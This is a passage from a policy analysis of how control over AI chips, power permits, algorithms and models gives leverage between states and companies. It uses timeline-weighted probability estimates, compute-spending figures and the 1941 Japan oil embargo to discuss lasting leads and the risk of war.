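A forecaster who is unsure when the decisive advance will come can weight each column by the probability of its date. One forecaster might give 50 percent to 2028, 30 percent to 2032 and 20 percent to 2040. If "barely" means a 10 percent chance that the shortage matters and "probably" means 70 percent, a DUV ban has a 26 percent chance of mattering when the advance comes. If there is a 30 percent chance that rivals must rediscover the secret method in 2028, the secret has a 15 percent chance of mattering.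 A forecaster who gives 10 percent to 2028, 30 percent to 2032 and 60 percent to 2040 would get 22 percent for the ban and 3 percent for the secret. The later forecast hardly changes the value of the ban, but the value of the secret depends almost entirely on when the advance comes.

The table follows a single algorithmic secret from January 2027, but a company that keeps making discoveries could have a new one in 2031. A series of secrets that each last a year could keep it ahead for much longer than the table shows, provided it keeps finding them faster than its rivals do.

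Bargaining also depends on when the rival expects AI to advance. A government that expects a decisive advance in 2028 would concede far more to avoid a shortage in 2027 than one that expects it in 2040. The controller could therefore demand more from a rival that expects the advance soon, even if that rival is wrong.

### Contests that involve companies

Chipmaking machines rank near the top when one state cuts off another. They matter much less to an AI company, which buys finished chips from the same few suppliers as its competitors and has no reason to build its own lithography machine.

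A government's main hold over a company at home is its power to refuse permission. A company with the money, chips and staff for a new data centre still needs a grid connection and, if it generates its own power, usually an air permit. The earlier estimate for a gigawatt in the United States was three to seven years, and money can't always shorten that. If the advance comes in 2028, a refusal in January 2027 could leave the company without the site when it needs it most.

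The government can also decide where companies may send chips. If the company moved abroad, it would find little spare computing power there. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. All other countries together have about 18 percent. Epoch AI estimates that building a new gigawatt site takes about two years. Even with a site, the company would need chips, and the American government could refuse to let them leave the country.

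Researchers and algorithms give the government less leverage. The company already has both, and its staff would be hard to replace if the government drove them away.

A company can also withhold its best model from a government, but the leverage this gives is usually brief because other companies sell models that are nearly as good. The US Defense Department has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release, according to the Modern War Institute. If the department can meet that target, it could replace a supplier within weeks. It would need longer if the supplier's best model were well ahead of any model its competitors had released.

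An AI company can replace researchers in weeks or months and algorithms in months, so the allocation of chips and power may matter most in a contest between two such companies. As of late 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Several also develop models that compete with their customers' models.

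A laboratory that loses its place with one supplier may not find another with capacity to spare. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute, so a supplier could give one laboratory a large advantage by moving existing chips to it from other uses.

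Even a short delay could leave a laboratory far behind. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Suppose two laboratories start level, and one can't expand for a year while the other triples its spending. The first would end the year with a third of its competitor's compute, or less than a quarter if each dollar also bought 49 percent more computing, the average annual gain since 2023. When the leading models are only months apart, that gap could decide which laboratory leads.

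### Whether control produces results

Keohane and Nye warn that a country in the stronger position can still fail to get what it wants, for example if the weaker side cares more about the dispute or is more united. They found that Canada often got its way in disputes with the United States, although it depended much more on the trade between them. CSIS gives more recent examples of how pressure can have unintended effects. American chip controls disrupted the supply chains of allied carmakers, and sanctions on those who traded with Russia strained the coalition that was supposed to enforce them.

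This is a strong objection to using control for bargaining. The formula for $k$ gives the most a rival should concede, and the actual concession could easily be zero. Slowing a rival is different because it doesn't require the rival's agreement. A Chinese laboratory without enough chips trains smaller models whether or not Beijing makes a concession.

But better models do not automatically make a country more powerful. The Modern War Institute essay argues that military advantage will go to whoever puts AI to use fastest, and that China has designed its institutions for this. The US Army, by contrast, trains officers in AI and then promotes them less often than their peers. If the United States had a model six months before China but took 18 months to get it into military use, while China took nine, China would be using an equivalent model three months before the United States.

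That argument is weaker for an AI that does AI research. The company that builds the model is its first user and doesn't have to wait for an army to buy it. Slow adoption would still limit what a government gained from the results.

### Whether a lead could become permanent

Past leads in AI have not lasted long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, concludes that governments should not give up safety rules for an advantage that disappears within months. The Modern War Institute essay also gives reasons to doubt that leads will last, partly because chips get past limits on their sale and those limits tend not to survive changes in politics.

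But a gap in test scores is a poor measure of a lead. Scores can converge because both sides are near the top of a test, and the tests cover only released models. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making more chips in China. It was much less sure about the longer run. Tang Jie, the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening.

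The main reason to expect a longer lead in future is that AI could speed up its own development. A six-month lead would then contain more progress, although faster progress doesn't lengthen the lead by itself, since a follower that goes through the same stages six months later is still six months behind. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a six-month lead gives about a fourfold advantage in effective compute. If progress ran at twice that pace, the same lead would give a 15-fold advantage, and at four times the pace, about 225-fold.

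The lead could become permanent if the leader used that advantage before the follower caught up, perhaps by breaking into the follower's computers, buying up the chips it needs or developing weapons that deter it from competing. It could also become permanent if the follower had too few chips to run AI researchers in large numbers, and so couldn't go through the same stages at all. Control over chips would then have to last only until the leader was far enough ahead, which on the shortest timelines might be a year or two.

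How likely this is depends on whether research keeps accelerating. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but the redactions make that hard to judge. The models' failure to design useful evaluations suggests that research still depends partly on human judgement. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow the leader.

Theft could end a lead in algorithms almost immediately. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. China would still need chips to run it. Control of chips would then be worth more than any secret, and the computing capacity China rents would become more valuable to it.

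A permanent lead might not benefit the country that has it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on course to make such an AI reliably follow human intentions, and that using it to improve itself could end very badly. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Control over a rival's chips might help, because a leader that is a year ahead could stop for several months to test its models and still be ahead. But this helps only if the leader does stop, and Abiri argues that governments and companies in the race keep finding reasons not to.

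### When a rival answers with force

The belief that a lead could become permanent also gives a rival its strongest reason to fight. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is a warning. The United States had supplied most of Japan's oil and cut off those supplies that summer. Japan had stocks for roughly two years and no adequate replacement, so each month it waited left it with less fuel for a war, and it attacked in December. A calculation like the ones above would have correctly predicted a long and very damaging shortage, but not that Japan would fight rather than concede.

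A rival short of chips could respond similarly, by sabotaging data centres or blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. A country that could no longer buy those chips would lose less than its opponents if the factories stopped. The danger would be greatest if both sides expected a decisive advance within a year or two, because the rival would not have time to make enough chips itself.

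So far China has responded to chip controls with state investment and export restrictions of its own. It also has more alternatives than Japan had, since it makes some AI chips at home and rents many more abroad. Those alternatives weaken the controls, but they also give China something to lose in a war over Taiwan and a reason to think it can catch up peacefully. A country that cut off all these alternatives would slow its rival the most but also run the greatest risk of war.
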